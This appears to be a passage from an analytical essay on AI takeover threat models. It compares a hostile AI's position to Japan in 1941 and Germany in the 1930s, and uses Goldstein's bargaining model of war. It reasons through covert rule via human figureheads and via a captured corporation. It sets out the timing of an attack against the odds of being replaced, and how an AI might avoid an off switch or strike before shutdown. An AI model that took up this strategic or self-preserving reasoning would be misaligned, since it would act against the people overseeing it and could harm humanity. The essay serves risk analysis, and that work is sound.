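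Mass killing would be suicidal for any AI that was not self-sufficient. The historical comparison is no guide to an AI that did not care whether it survived, because the governments that gambled on short wars in 1914 and 1941 all expected to survive, and their plans make sense only on that assumption.

Taking over a government does not require self-sufficiency. In his review, Kokotajlo wrote that he was imagining AI systems gaining control of a corporation that had built or bought them, and the corporation then gaining control of the American government from within. He was not imagining a corporation fighting a war against the United States. People would go on running the factories, and any mobilisation would serve the adversary.

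An AI would probably take power in one country first. The essay on robotic infrastructure argues that political systems differ too much for an AI to easily take power in every country at once. According to the essay, the AI would rule secretly through human figureheads, and the first takeover would create a natural pause in which other countries or other AI systems could respond.

During that pause the adversary, like past attackers, would control one state and might face a coalition of the rest. Its prospects would depend largely on which state it controlled. An AI that controlled the world's largest economy would not be an industrially weaker attacker. If the United States had fought on Germany's side in 1942, that side would have had about 2.7 times the combined GDP of Britain and the Soviet Union.

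Human collaborators have a similar effect on a smaller scale. The third premise treats people as a single side, but a company or government that worked with the AI, knowingly or not, would add its factories to the AI's resources. The more the AI relied on collaborators, the more damage they could do by withdrawing or changing sides once they understood what they were helping.

### Waiting for automated industry

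An attacker has to hurry only if waiting would make it weaker, and Karnofsky expects waiting to make hostile AI systems stronger. In his main scenario, people make AI systems numerous and powerful because doing so is profitable, and so build the industrial base that hostile systems would later use against them. Meanwhile, the hostile systems mostly wait for an opportunity to attack.

Under a similar arrangement, the Soviet Union delivered grain and oil to Germany until the invasion. But Germany used up those supplies, whereas robots and automated factories would accumulate. If their numbers grew fast enough, the parity date in the race model would never come, and each year of peace would favour the adversary. The argument would then apply to people, who would have to act before industry could run without them.

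An AI adversary might still be unable to wait, for reasons unrelated to factories. Its owners could replace it with a newer system that had different goals, a rival AI might act first, or researchers might find a way to detect hostile systems. Suppose an AI system has a 10 per cent chance of success if it acts today and a 60 per cent chance in three years, when robots do most of the work. If its owners have a 50 per cent chance of replacing it each year, it has a 12.5 per cent chance of lasting three years. Waiting then gives it a 7.5 per cent chance of success, slightly lower than if it acts now. If the yearly chance of replacement is 30 per cent, waiting gives it about a 21 per cent chance of success, twice as high as if it acts now.

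The pressure to act early therefore depends on how often developers replace their systems and whether successive systems would share goals. If each system expected its successor to continue its work, the adversary would lose nothing when a system was replaced.

### Why sudden changes are dangerous

Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war to ask whether people and AI systems would fight. In this model, two sides fight because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's and are roughly as powerful as people, since much weaker systems would pose little threat and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. In his account, people are the side that would lose by waiting, because they can expect AI systems to become stronger and demand better terms later.

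How much stronger one side becomes, and how quickly, makes a large difference. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 units of resources this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would destroy a fifth of the total and give the rest to the winner. If people have an 80 per cent chance of winning now, fighting is worth 128 units to them, 80 per cent of the remaining 160.

| People's chance of winning next year | What a war next year would be worth to them | Most they can count on if they wait | War now? |
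| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 24 | 124 | Yes |
| 60% | 48 | 148 | Avoidable |

The third column is based on the AI systems handing over everything this year, the most they could offer, and next year only as much as people could expect to win by fighting then. If people's chance of winning is about to fall to 30 per cent, even that offer is worse for them than fighting now. If it will fall only to 60 per cent, the two sides can find a deal that both prefer to war.

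Goldstein therefore worries most about abrupt changes. He cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational rivals may be able to keep adjusting a bargain if power shifts gradually. AI progress may be less gradual. Systems have sometimes gained new abilities suddenly as developers trained them with more computing power, and AI increasingly helps improve AI. People who expected such a jump might attack first, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor. AI systems that foresaw this might strike before people did.

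An AI adversary could have reason to attack early, even though delay would otherwise favour it, because humans might decide to shut it down long before any economy had mobilised.

Some obvious compromises would make the problem worse. AI systems that accepted an off switch would immediately become weaker and could not count on fair treatment afterwards. If people instead allowed AI systems to improve themselves, they would be agreeing to the change they feared. Goldstein compares such bargains to disputes over strategically valuable territory, where whoever receives it gains the power to demand more.

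His argument is more persuasive for cyber power than for industrial power. A new version of an AI system might be much better at breaking into computers on the day it starts running. A sudden improvement in its ability to design robots would take longer to matter, because someone would still have to build the factories, and people could see them being built. As long as war depended on physical industry, power would probably shift more slowly than AI systems' test scores.

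Dependence on people also makes war more damaging to AI systems, since it would destroy what keeps them running. In the model, a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Goldstein recommends encouraging trade between people and AI systems partly for this reason. He also suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and measuring them better. Automation would gradually remove the restraint that comes from dependence unless trade gave AI systems another reason to keep the peace.

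### Three positions and their nearest precedents

Each of the three positions an AI adversary could have towards industry resembles a different historical case.

| Position | Nearest case | What they share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependent on human industry | Japan in 1941 | The future enemy controls a vital supply |
| Working from inside human industry | Germany in occupied western Europe | Other people's factories and workers do the producing |
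| Owning an automated base | Germany in the late 1930s | The industrial base is still growing, and rivals may respond to it |

Japan had far more time than an AI dependent on humans would have. Its army could also seize more oil wells, while the AI could not run a captured power station without human staff. Japan could have accepted American terms instead of fighting, but the owners of an AI system that had tried to overpower them would probably shut it down.

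Firms in western Europe worked on German orders after the German army had conquered the region, and everyone knew who was in charge. An AI adversary would have no army to enforce its orders, and people who discovered its control could stop obeying. Until they discovered it, however, they would have no reason to go into hiding as many Dutch and French workers did.

Germany also deprived factories in occupied western Europe of coal and raw materials because it wanted these for its own factories. An AI adversary with no industry elsewhere would have a strong reason to keep its host country's factories supplied, so it might get more production from them than Germany got from the factories it occupied.

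Germany in the late 1930s had to decide whether to fight with its rearmament half finished or wait while its rivals rearmed. An AI with a small automated base would face a similar choice. Waiting too long was bound to hurt Germany because its rivals had more room to expand, but a base of robots that could build more robots might grow faster than any human economy.

Germany also made its own position much worse. *Fireside Friday, February 23, 2024 (On the Military Failures of Fascism)*, a post on the historical blog ACOUP, stresses that Hitler chose to go to war with the Soviet Union and the United States while still fighting Britain. An AI that openly threatened everyone could not choose its enemies, and might face all of them at once. If its industrial base was already large and growing faster than theirs, the closest precedent would be the United States in 1941, which needed time to turn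 its industry into armed forces but did not need to win quickly.
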